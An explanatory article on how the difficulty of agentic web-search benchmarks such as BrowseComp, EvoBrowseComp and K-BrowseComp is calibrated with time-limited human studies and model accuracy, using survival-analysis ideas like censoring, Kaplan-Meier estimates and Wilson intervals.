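# Calibrating the difficulty of agentic benchmarks with time-limited human attempts and model accuracy

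## Why benchmark makers test people as well as models

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI model must solve through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or using a computer. In older tests, language models mostly answered a question and were graded on the reply. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses the result of each action to choose the next, often dozens of times before it answers. Benchmark makers publish the share of tasks that each model solves, and many also publish the share that people solve.

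Benchmark makers measure human performance with a time-bounded human study, in which participants other than the task writers attempt some or all of the tasks with a stated maximum or minimum working time. The participants' solve rate is the share of attempted tasks that they answer correctly under the study's rules. Readers tend to judge a benchmark's difficulty from this solve rate and model accuracy together, which works only if they know how the makers ran the study and what they meant it to establish.

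### Scoring a run

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, defines terms that fit most of these benchmarks. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Every score therefore measures the model and harness together. A grader then checks whether the run succeeded. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests the finished program must pass. For search questions, it is often another language model that compares the final answer with an answer key.

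The makers also set a budget, which limits the minutes, search calls, steps or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a solver may use on one task. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a set of web-search questions about Korea, allowed each model ten search calls per question.

The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so benchmark makers state results as chances. Pass@1 is the chance that a model succeeds in one run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its runs are independent, then

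pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Benchmark makers average scores over tasks, which can hide how a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 40%. One has a 40% chance on every task, so its pass@4 is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. The other always solves the same 40% of the tasks and cannot solve the rest, so its pass@4 is still 40%. Human studies often give each task to one participant for one attempt, as Lee and colleagues did, so their results are most naturally compared with pass@1.

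### What a score of 40% leaves open

A model may score 40% because the tasks are hard, because of faults in the tasks or the grader, or because the tools don't suit it. Benchmark makers can't tell which from the score alone.

A well-documented example is CORE-Bench, a Princeton University benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% in the Princeton group's own harness. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor described what happened next in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and it scored 78%. The group then checked the remaining failures by hand. On eight tasks the grader had rejected correct work, in some cases over tiny rounding differences. Another task was impossible because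 the paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer existed. Correcting these faults raised the score to 95%, and the leaderboard page for Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* now lists the benchmark as solved. The score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. Many of the grading faults had gone unnoticed when the best agents scored around 20%, because few runs got far enough to trigger them.

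Search benchmarks are just as sensitive to tools. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 423 questions in 13 languages. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 31.7% of them with its built-in search and 22.2% with Exa, an outside search service. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19.2% to 26.7% with the same switch, so the choice of search tool changed which model scored higher. With a framework that divides the work among several agents, 93 runs crashed and counted as wrong answers.

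A limit on tool calls can also distort a score. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at a high reasoning setting but only 16.5% at the maximum setting, where three quarters of its runs exceeded the limit.

Models that remember answers make a search benchmark look easier than it is. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a well-known search benchmark, at least once in four closed-book tries, meaning without search or other tools. A score of 40% on BrowseComp could therefore involve very little searching.

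A score of zero can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many runs, the most likely cause is a broken task. Benchmark makers recruit people partly because a person who solves the task shows that it isn't broken.

### Solvability, discovery difficulty and best human performance

Makers run human studies for several purposes, and each purpose calls for a different design.

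A task is solvable if it has a correct answer that a solver can reach from the material available. One success proves this, however much help the solver had. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader. Wang and colleagues did something similar for EvoBrowseComp, whose questions come from an automated pipeline. They judged that answering on the open web would be too hard for their human checkers, so they gave the checkers the list of evidence behind each question. For 400 questions, the checkers assessed whether the evidence was correct, whether the question matched it and was unambiguous, and whether the answer followed. All three held for 87.8% of the questions.

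Discovery difficulty is how hard it is to find the answer without being shown the path to it. Measuring it requires participants who have never seen the evidence. In a separate exercise, Wang and colleagues gave six such people up to two hours per question, and they solved 22%. The check on the evidence helps interpret that figure, because if about 12% of the questions are flawed, those flaws may explain some of the failures, but not most of them.

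Best human performance is what skilled people achieve with ample time, good tools and each other's help. Measuring it requires experts, a reason for them to persist and probably several attempts per task. Few studies of search benchmarks come close, and Lee and colleagues say theirs does not. They describe their half-hour attempts as a calibration of discovery difficulty, not a measure of human performance with unlimited time, collaboration or specialised tools. Outscoring participants in such a study shows that a model can beat people working under a time limit, which is useful to know but a much weaker result than beating people at their best.

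A high human solve rate shows that most of the tasks are solvable and sets a lower bound on the best human performance. A low solve rate shows only how often people found a solution in the time allowed, so the benchmark makers have to establish solvability in some other way.

### Why finding an answer can be hard when checking it is easy

One K-BrowseComp question starts from South Korea's June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The solver must identify the literary work in question 29 of the Korean-language paper, then name the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that the work's author published in their lifetime.

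The question writer submitted the answer along with the steps for reaching it. The work is by the poet Lee Su-ik, whose tenth collection has a title meaning "I Heard Love for the First Time". The thirteenth entry in its online table of contents is "Flowers Rising Upward". A checker with these steps needs to look up only a handful of facts.

A solver starts with none of those names. They have to find out what an old exam question was about, then put the poet's books in order and decide which ones count as collections. If they miscount by one, they will copy the thirteenth title from the wrong book and see no sign of the mistake in the title itself.

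Other K-BrowseComp questions apply several conditions to one answer instead of chaining them. One asks for a song that is the fourth track on an album from 2025, has a five-character title and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times. Checking one song takes a couple of minutes, but the solver has a year's worth of albums to search.

Question writers create this imbalance on purpose by starting from a fact they already know and working back to a question. This is why a benchmark can have a fully verified answer key and still have a very low solve rate. Lee and colleagues started from the answers and checked each one, along with every path, against public sources. Native Korean speakers, starting from the questions with 30 minutes for each, solved just one of 30 hand-written questions. *LiveBrowseComp* also divides its review this way, with one group of verifiers retracing the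 evidence for each question and other people attempting the question using only web search.

### Four outcomes for one task

The two solve rates are more informative when people and models attempt the same tasks, which is called an item-matched comparison. Each task then has one of four outcomes. The last column of the table counts these outcomes for 30 HyperBrowseComp questions that both native speakers and Gemini 3.7 Flash attempted.

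| Who solves the task | What this suggests | What else could explain it | HyperBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the model | The task is solvable, and both can find the answer within their budgets | The model may have recalled the answer without searching | 8 |
| Only people | The task is sound, and the model or its tools lack something | The model had an unlucky run, or its harness crashed | 7 |
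| Only the model | The answer is reachable, but people need more time or a wider search | The model recalled the answer or guessed well | 5 |
| Neither | The task is very hard | The question, the answer key or the grader is faulty | 10 |

Aji and colleagues report that people answered 15 of the 30 questions correctly, the model answered 13, and both answered 8. The totals are similar, but people alone answered 7 questions and the model alone answered 5, so their results differed on 12 of the 30. If difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for the model, both would still answer 15 × 13 / 30, or 6.5, of the same questions correctly on average, which is only slightly fewer than the 8 observed. In this sample, difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for the model, though 30 questions are too few to settle the matter.

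The bottom row is the hardest to interpret, because nobody gives the expected answer whether a task is faulty or just very hard. Independent checks of the evidence help to distinguish the two. In HyperBrowseComp, a second annotator had confirmed the answer and its sources for every question, so difficulty is the more likely explanation for most of the ten. If many solvers arrive at the same "wrong" answer, the question may well have two right answers. Wang and colleagues checked for this in EvoBrowseComp by having six models answer each question three times and removing the question if more than 80% of the answers agreed on the same incorrect one.

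Questions in the "only the model" row need a closed-book test, in which the model answers with its tools switched off. If it gives the same answer, its success can't be used to judge how hard the answer is to find.

### The two-hour attempt

Much of this practice goes back to BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025. It consists of 1,266 questions with short answers that take persistent searching to find. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how BrowseComp's question writers worked. They started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. They checked that a few simple searches and the leading models of the day failed to find the answer, and they made the question harder if another person found it within ten minutes.

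Later authors associate BrowseComp with questions that people fail to solve in two hours. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe it as a set of questions that people with a web browser cannot solve in that time. This is too strong, since the participants in *LiveBrowseComp* solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

Later makers applied the two-hour threshold in different ways. EvoBrowseComp, whose human study explicitly follows BrowseComp, ends each attempt after two hours. LiveBrowseComp lets participants give up only after working for at least two hours. The same minimum applied to its question writers, who first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. Other makers chose different times. Lee and colleagues capped attempts at 30 minutes, and Aji and colleagues let participants give up after an hour.

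Whether two hours is a cap or a minimum affects what can be inferred from an unsolved question about human time, the time a competent person needs to complete a task. An unsolved attempt is censored, because the time needed is known only to exceed the time spent. Participants who work until a two-hour cap without an answer have all spent the same time, whereas under a two-hour minimum one may stop at two hours and another may continue for several more.

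## What a solve rate under a time limit measures

Under a time limit, a participant has to find the answer and find it soon enough. Let T be the time they would need to reach the correct answer if they could keep working, and let b be the limit. The participant succeeds if T is no greater than b. Across all the attempts in a study, the solve rate therefore estimates the probability

F(b) = P(T ≤ b).

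The solve rate F(b) never falls as the limit b grows, because anyone who needs less than 30 minutes also needs less than two hours. A study with a single limit measures only one point on this curve. If participants solve 15% of the tasks in 30 minutes, F(120) could be anything from 15% to 100%. If a study also records when each success came, readers can work out the solve rate at every shorter limit.

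The formula assumes that people work the same way whatever the limit, but they may not. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, a paper about timed exams, describes a score based only on right and wrong answers as a measure of effective ability, the ability people show at the speed they work. Someone with half an hour may skim pages they would read closely with two hours. The successes in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour study may therefore differ from those in a 30-minute study.

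### Faster people and faulty tasks

F depends on who the participants are. Researchers in psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, often model the time a person spends on an item with a lognormal distribution. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Timed Tests* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the logarithm of that time equals the item's time intensity minus the person's speed, plus random variation. The model covers the time to any answer, right or wrong, and handles correctness separately, but the same form also works as a rough description of T.

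Suppose that an ordinary participant needs a median of 100 minutes for a type of task, and that the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 1. This person has an 11% chance of finishing within 30 minutes and a 57% chance of finishing within two hours. For someone twice as fast, the chances are 30% and 81%. In this model, doubling a person's speed has the same effect as doubling the time limit, so participants who are twice as fast would have the same solve rate in one hour as ordinary participants in two.

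Faulty tasks lower the solve rate at every limit. If a share q of the tasks has no reachable answer, or has a wrong answer in the key, and nobody scores on those tasks, then

solve rate = (1 − q)F(b),

where F now describes only the sound tasks. However long people work, the solve rate can't exceed 1 − q. For EvoBrowseComp, the evidence check by Wang and colleagues puts q at about 12%, so the human solve rate of 22% becomes 22 / 0.88, or 25%, for the sound questions. This correction is only as good as the check behind it. Without such a check, a solve rate of 22% fits a flawless benchmark with F(b) = 22% as well as one in which half the tasks are broken and F(b) = 44%.

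### Too little time or too little ability

Some participants would never find the answer, however long they worked, so their T is infinite and F levels off below 100% even when every task is sound. Psychometricians have worried about mixing slowness with inability since the 1930s. The history in van der Linden's *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009) starts with Louis Thurstone, who in 1937 drew one person's chance of success on an item as a surface that falls as the item gets harder and rises with time. He defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have a 50% chance of success given infinite time.

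Harold Gulliksen later separated two ideal kinds of test. A pure speed test has an endless supply of items that everyone can answer, so scores depend only on how fast people work. A pure power test has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit. Time-limited human studies mix the two, because the tasks vary in difficulty but people may run out of time on tasks they could otherwise solve.

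Models differ on whether a person would always succeed given enough time. In Edward Roskam's model, which van der Linden reviews, the odds of a correct answer are proportional to the time spent. A person with a 20% chance of success at 30 minutes (odds of one to four) has a 33% chance at an hour (one to two) and a 50% chance at two hours (even odds), and is certain to succeed with unlimited time. In Wang and Hanson's 2005 model, extra time also helps, but the chance of success approaches a ceiling set by the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The ceiling seems more realistic for search questions, because a participant who has misread a clue may keep looking in the wrong place no matter how much time they have.

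Lee and Ying (2014), in *A Mixture Cure-Rate Model for Responses and Response Times in Time-Limit Tests*, use a statistical model to try to separate failures due to low proficiency from failures due to lack of time. Cure-rate models come from medicine, where some patients never relapse and the rest relapse after varying delays. In a timed test, a person who would never solve the item corresponds to a cured patient. The resulting solve rate has the same form as (1 − q)F(b), except that q now also includes sound tasks that are too hard for the person. Timing data alone can't divide q between broken tasks and tasks that are too hard. If people's solve rate levels off at 70%, someone has to inspect the other 30% of the tasks to find out which are broken.

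A slow stretch of the curve can also look like its ceiling. For example, if a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and in each half hour participants solve half of the remaining easy tasks and 5% of the remaining hard ones, they solve about 28 tasks in the first half hour and only about 5 in the fourth. By two hours the solve rate is 56% and seems to be levelling off. Progress has slowed because few easy tasks remain, not because any task has become harder. Participants are still solving the hard tasks slowly, and if those percentages held, they would reach 82% after ten hours.

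*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a related result for curves that plot AI agents' success against task length. A curve that seems to show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on can also arise from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk of failure. Under some assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these two explanations. Human studies that give each task to only one participant lack such repeated attempts.

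### Rules for ending an attempt

"Two hours per question" can refer to several different rules. The table lists five and describes what the solve rate measures under each.

| Rule | When an unsolved attempt ends | What the solve rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cap with one answer | At a wrong answer or at the limit | The chance that the participant's only answer is correct and in time |
| Cap with retries | At the limit | The chance of reaching the correct answer in time, with rejected answers as extra clues |
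| Minimum before giving up | When the participant chooses, once the minimum has passed | The chance of success before the participant's patience runs out |
| Soft limit | When the participant judges that further work is pointless, or has worked long enough | The chance of success, given the participant's own judgement of when to stop |
| One limit for a batch | When the time for the whole batch runs out | The chance of success in the time that earlier tasks have left over |

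K-BrowseComp allowed one answer per attempt, within 30 minutes. Lee and colleagues recorded 60 attempts, of which 9 ended in correct answers, 7 in wrong ones and 44 in blanks, for a solve rate of 15%. A wrong answer ended the attempt early, and the person might have found the right one in the remaining time. If all seven had done so, the solve rate would have been 27%, so the share of these attempts solvable within 30 minutes lies between 15% and 27%.

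Under this rule, right and wrong answers are what statisticians call competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the other. The solve rate then estimates the probability that an attempt has ended by a given time and for a given reason, which *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* defines as a cumulative incidence function. The solve rate depends on both how well people search and how cautious they are. A blank scored zero, so participants had little to lose by guessing in the last minute. They don't seem to have done this often, since 44 attempts ended blank.

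In EvoBrowseComp, a participant who gave a wrong answer kept working until the two-hour cap, so Wang and colleagues report only two outcomes, solved within two hours or given up after two hours. Retries raise the solve rate, sometimes by a lot. If a participant has narrowed a search to four equally likely candidates and can't separate them, a single answer has a 25% chance of being right, but retries let them submit each candidate until one is accepted. A model that submits a single answer faces a harder test, so a fair comparison would also let it try again after a rejection.

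*LiveBrowseComp* sets a two-hour minimum before people can give up on a task, but gives no upper limit. Its human solve rates, 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on the new questions, are therefore only upper bounds on F(120), because some of the successes may have come after two hours. If everyone obeys the minimum, the share of attempts that succeed within two hours is a direct estimate of F(120), with no correction for people who gave up earlier. EvoBrowseComp's 22% and LiveBrowseComp's 31% can't by themselves show which questions are harder, because people had to stop at two hours on EvoBrowseComp but could continue on LiveBrowseComp.

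Once the minimum time has passed, the result depends on persistence. Two people may both need 150 minutes for a question, but if one gives up after 125 minutes and the other works for 180, only the second solves it. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* notes that the usual models of test scores combine capability and persistence in a single number. One alternative is to model each attempt as a race between finding an answer and giving up, regardless of why the person gives up.

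*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks that require sources for each claim, used a soft time limit. Its seven participants could abandon a task after 30 minutes if they saw no clear path to a solution, or after more than an hour regardless. This saves hours of hopeless searching, but the time people spend then depends on how well the search is going. A person who wrongly thinks they are making no progress quits early, so the solve rate partly measures how well people judge their own progress.

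School and admissions exams usually set one time limit for a whole batch of questions, so the time available for each question depends on how long the earlier ones took. If someone has two hours for four questions, solves the first in 50 minutes and the second in 40, and is still working on the third when time runs out, they had 30 minutes for the third and none for the fourth. The fourth question still counts as a failure in a solve rate of two out of four, although the person never saw it.

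Unreached questions are common. Guo and colleagues cite a study of the GMAT, the business school admissions test, in which between 4.6% and 52.1% of test takers, depending on their region, left at least one verbal question unreached. Dropping these questions from the data doesn't solve the problem, because slow workers leave more of them and speed is often related to ability. Guo and colleagues instead use the fact that the first unreached question would have taken longer than the time left. Ignoring this fact can bias the estimates of people's speed, and of their ability too when speed and ability are correlated. A benchmark maker who must use a single limit could at least put the questions in a different order for each participant, so that the same ones don't always come last.

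### Working with unfinished attempts

Censored attempts, the ones that end unsolved, still carry information. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death or relapse, can use it. For each attempt, researchers see only the smaller of two times, the solve time T and the censoring time C, as *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains. Dropping censored attempts makes tasks look quicker than they are. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, leaves failed human attempts out of its time estimates, and one of its researchers acknowledges that including them through survival analysis would lengthen those estimates.

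Suppose a study collects 100 attempts, each capped at two hours, and lets people give up after one hour. The numbers below are invented.

| Time | Attempts still going beforehand | What happens | Attempts still going afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 minutes | 100 | 20 succeed | 80 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 80 | 10 succeed | 70 |
| At 60 minutes | 70 | 15 people give up | 55 |
| 60 to 120 minutes | 55 | 5 succeed | 50 |

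The raw solve rate is 35 out of 100, or 35%. It counts the 15 abandoned attempts as failures at two hours, even though nobody knows how they would have turned out. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, handles them differently. It estimates the chance of remaining unsolved in each period from the attempts still in progress, then multiplies these chances together:

(80/100) × (70/80) × (50/55) = 0.636.

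The estimated chance of solving a task within two hours is therefore 1 − 0.636, or 36.4%. The last fraction has 55 in the denominator because only 55 attempts continued into the second hour. Five of those (9.1%) succeeded. The calculation in effect assumes that the abandoned attempts would have succeeded at the same rate, which adds 1.4 expected successes to the 35 observed.

Statisticians call that assumption non-informative censoring. It means that when someone stops, we learn only that they would have needed longer. The assumption is reasonable when the experimenter sets the stopping time in advance. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logical formulas, used Kaplan-Meier to estimate running times because some runs would have taken too long to finish. It set a cutoff for each formula beforehand, so no run could be stopped because it was going badly.

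If the 15 people who gave up did so because their tasks were harder than the rest, they would have succeeded at a lower rate than the 55 who continued, and 36.4% is too high. If none of the 15 would have found the answer by two hours, the true figure is 35%. The estimate could also be too low, because some people might have been close to an answer when they left for another appointment. If five of the 15 would have succeeded, the true figure would be 40%.

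The correction is small in this example because few people gave up and few succeeded afterwards, but it could decide the result in other studies. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts succeed within 30 minutes, then 60 people who see no clear path give up, and 10 of the remaining 20 succeed by two hours. The raw solve rate is 30%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 60%, because it applies the 50% success rate of the people who stayed to those who gave up. The people who stayed probably did so because they were making progress. A soft limit like the one *Mind2Web 2* used makes this pattern likely, and in that case the raw rate may well be closer to the truth.

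No analysis of the recorded times can settle which figure is right. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* points out that researchers can never test the assumption of independent censoring on the observed data, though accounting for known differences between cases makes it more plausible. Benchmark makers could do this by estimating separate curves for each question type or participant. That still wouldn't account for anything a participant learned during the search that the researchers didn't record.

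Reporting bounds is safer. In the example with 15 abandoned attempts, the result at two hours lies between 35%, if none of them would have succeeded, and 50%, if all of them would. These bounds require no assumption about why people stopped, but they leave a wide range. Medical researchers narrow such ranges with outside knowledge. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025), for example, lets clinicians specify the longest expected survival of a patient who has left a trial. Similarly, a benchmark maker could read the browsing records of the abandoned attempts and judge that at most one in five was heading towards the answer. The upper bound would then fall from 50% to 38%, and readers who disagreed could substitute their own estimate.

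Such bounds apply only up to the cap. In the example, fifty people were still working at two hours, and the data don't show how many would have finished in three.

### How people and a model can swap places

A model also has a curve of this kind, and its shape may be quite different. Let b be the number of minutes allowed, and suppose that the solve rates are

- for the model, 45% × (1 − e^(−b/10))
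- for people, 80% × (1 − e^(−b/90)).

These curves are invented. The model solves a task quickly or not at all, and can solve at most 45% of the tasks. People are much slower but could eventually solve 80%.

| Limit | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 28% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 43% | 23% |
| 60 minutes | 45% | 39% |
| 120 minutes | 45% | 59% |
| 240 minutes | 45% | 74% |

The curves cross at about 74 minutes. With the same tasks, people and model, a benchmark maker who set a 30-minute limit would correctly report that the model beat people by 20 points, and one who set a two-hour limit would correctly report that people beat the model by 14.

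If neither people nor the model can solve the faulty tasks, both curves shrink by the same factor of 1 − q, where q is the share of tasks that are faulty. The curves still cross at the same time limit, but the gap between them narrows. With 12% of the tasks faulty, people's lead at two hours falls from 14 points to 12.

In practice, people and models rarely work under the same time limit. K-BrowseComp limited people by minutes and models by search calls, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Such a benchmark therefore fixes a point on each curve separately. On the invented curves, the model would lead by 22 points if people had 30 minutes and the model had two hours, but people would lead by 31 points if they had two hours and the model had ten minutes.

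Some comparisons don't depend on these choices. If the model's solve rate on its smallest budget is higher than the people's rate on their largest, the model leads at every combination of budgets within those ranges. Showing this requires model runs on a small budget and either a long human study or good records of human completion times. A single pair of solve rates can't rule out that the order reverses at other budgets.

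## Search questions attempted by people under a time limit

The two-hour threshold comes from BrowseComp, which has the largest human study of this kind. In 2025, Wei and colleagues gave almost all of its questions to people from the group that had written them, but nobody attempted their own questions. Participants searched the web without AI assistants and could move on from a question if they hadn't solved it after two hours.

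Participants answered about 29% of the questions and gave up on the rest. About 86% of their answers, covering about 25% of all the questions, matched the answer key. Some of the other 4% may also be correct, because the key may be wrong or a question may have more than one valid answer. The solve rate therefore lies between 25% and 29%. With more than a thousand attempts, sampling error adds only about 2.5 percentage points either way.

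Participants who write such questions know how they are constructed, which probably helped. But the writers had already checked for easy questions and removed them, including any that an early version of OpenAI's search agent Deep Research could answer, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

Faulty questions may account for some of the failures. Wei and colleagues published the questions and answers without the web pages that support them, so Chen, Ma and colleagues had to reconstruct the evidence for *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025). They asked OpenAI's o3 to find supporting pages, and dropped 261 questions because o3 supplied no usable evidence or the pages wouldn't download. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, marking the passage that justified each clue. If evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before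 rejecting the question. They passed 830 questions and rejected 175, or 17%.

In most of the rejected cases the students couldn't find enough evidence. This doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because obscure evidence is hard to find even for a checker who knows the answer. Even if all 175 questions were unanswerable, and the benchmark as a whole had the same share of unanswerable questions, the human solve rate on the answerable ones would rise from 25% to about 30% (25 / 0.83), and most of the failures would still need another explanation.

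### BrowseComp now that models score over 90%

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, the company gives its BrowseComp score as 91.5%. Steel.dev, a site that compiles published results, gave these scores in October 2026:

| System | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | Anthropic | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents in parallel | OpenAI | 92.2% |
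| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 90.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5, single agent | Anthropic | 88.0% |

The developers measured these scores themselves, with their own tools and budgets. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, ran its own test in August. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search tool, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. Anthropic's 90.8% for the same model falls inside that range. The range is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table, excluding the single-agent Mythos run, so small differences at the top mean little.

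The high scores also limit how many questions can be faulty. If OpenAI used all 1,266 questions, GPT-6 Astra missed about 108. Even if all of those were among the 175 that the students rejected, the model matched the answer key on at least 67 of the rejected questions. Those questions are most likely sound, and the evidence was just hard to find. The model may instead have seen the answers, since Wang and colleagues note that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data.

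Models now answer more than three times as many BrowseComp questions as people did in two hours. The human result is still good evidence that the answers are hard to find for a person working alone with a browser, but it no longer helps to judge how much room for improvement remains. For the leading models, that depends on the tenth of the questions they still miss, and the human study can't show whether those are the hardest ones or the faulty ones.

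It is also a poor measure of how much better models are at searching. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of ten million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words. That is about 250 times the 30,000 words a person can read in two hours at 250 words a minute, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the model may process the same text many times. Models also start with more knowledge. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models with no tools correctly answered an average of 26% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four tries, about the same share that people answered correctly with two hours on the web.

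### EvoBrowseComp and its 600 attempts

Wang and colleagues built EvoBrowseComp around facts from 2026 so that models would have to search for the answers. For the human study, they recruited six evaluators and gave each 100 questions. All six were proficient in English and Chinese, had a background in language technology, and held a master's degree or doctorate. None had seen the questions before. They could use a browser but no AI assistant. Two experts judged each answer, and evaluators who answered incorrectly could keep trying until they reached the two-hour limit.

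The evaluators solved 24.0% of the English questions and 20.0% of the Chinese ones. Overall, they succeeded in 132 of 600 attempts (22.0%). The other 468 attempts lasted two hours each, for a total of 936 hours of unsuccessful searching. That is 156 hours per evaluator, or almost four 40-hour weeks. They probably searched less hard on the last question than on the first, and any loss of effort would make the questions look harder than they are.

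The 46.2% scored by the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, covers only the English questions. It scored 38.3% on the Chinese ones, for an average of about 42%. The fair comparisons with people are therefore 46% against 24% in English, 38% against 20% in Chinese and 42% against 22% overall. In both languages, the model solved about 1.9 times as many questions as people did.

People scored higher than four of the 12 models in English and six in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 16.5% in English and 15.0% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute its low scores to the cap on tool calls. People had a time limit but no cap on searches. Any claim that models beat people on EvoBrowseComp therefore needs to specify the model, the language and the limits on both sides.

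Correcting for faulty questions raises the human rate from 22% to about 25%. This correction is based on a sample of 400 questions, of which 87.8% passed all the checks. The share of sound questions in the whole benchmark could plausibly be between 84% and 91%, which puts the corrected human rate between 24% and 26%.

The correction's assumption that nobody could solve a faulty question is less certain. The experts found that 9.2% of the questions were ambiguous or didn't match their evidence, and that 5.8% of the evidence lists contained an error, although they could infer every answer from its evidence list. A participant might still guess what an ambiguous question meant, or find the expected answer despite a mistake in one of the clues. If that happened often, the human rate on sound questions would be lower than 25%. The same correction would raise Claude Opus 4.8's score from 42% to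 48%, so the ratio between the model's score and the human rate would stay the same.

### Sixty half-hour attempts in K-BrowseComp

Lee and colleagues ran a much smaller study. They drew 30 questions at random from the 300 that people had written for K-BrowseComp, and 30 from a separate set of 100 that an AI agent had written and two smaller models had failed to answer. They divided the 60 questions among four native Korean speakers, who had half an hour per question and could use any search engine but no language models.

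For the comparison, Lee and colleagues used the answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already given to the same questions in the main test. They didn't run the model again, so they couldn't pick a better or worse run. However, they have only one run per question, and another might have produced a different result.

| Questions | People | 95% interval | GPT-5.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hand-written | 1 (3%) | 1–17% | 15 (50%) | 33–67% |
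| 30 synthetic | 8 (27%) | 14–44% | 11 (37%) | 22–54% |
| All 60 | 9 (15%) | 8–26% | 26 (43%) | 32–56% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the sampling error of a proportion. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval contains every true solve rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few successes. For 1 success in 30, it gives −3% to 10%, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit.

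People did better on the synthetic questions than on the hand-written ones. If the two sets were equally hard for them, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would occur only about 2.6% of the time, so it probably isn't due to chance. GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse on the synthetic questions, as expected for questions that other models had failed. The size of both differences is very uncertain.

This makes the overall human solve rate of 15% hard to interpret, because it depends on the even split between hand-written and synthetic questions. The full benchmark has three hand-written questions for every synthetic one. Weighted in that proportion, the human solve rate falls to 9% and the model's rises to 47%. Lee and colleagues report model scores separately for the two sets, and the human results are also easier to understand that way.

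The number of answers submitted matters as much here as it did in BrowseComp. The four participants submitted 16 answers, 9 of them right, and left the other 44 questions blank. GPT-5.5 submitted 50 answers, 26 of them right, and declined to answer 10 questions. The participants' answers were right 56% of the time, and the model's 52%. The model got more of the 60 questions right (43%, compared with 15% for the participants) because it answered about three times as many. Someone who needs to rely on a single answer might care more about how often submitted answers are right than about the share of all questions answered correctly.

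The 44 blanks took 22 hours, and the results don't show how close the participants were to an answer on any of them. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a benchmark of 300 search questions involving images, also has a 30-minute limit, but its participants, who have PhD-level expertise, write down the main steps they took if they stop without a reliable answer. These notes would help distinguish a participant who had found the right book or album and was still checking it from one who had never found a useful lead.

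### What matching the questions adds

People and GPT-5.5 attempted the same 60 questions, so a lucky or unlucky selection of questions affects both. This matters most for the synthetic set. On the 30 synthetic questions that people attempted, GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% and people scored 26.7%, a ten-point lead for the model. GPT-5.5 scored only 26.0% on all 100 synthetic questions, so comparing that score with the people's score on their 30 would wrongly suggest a tie.

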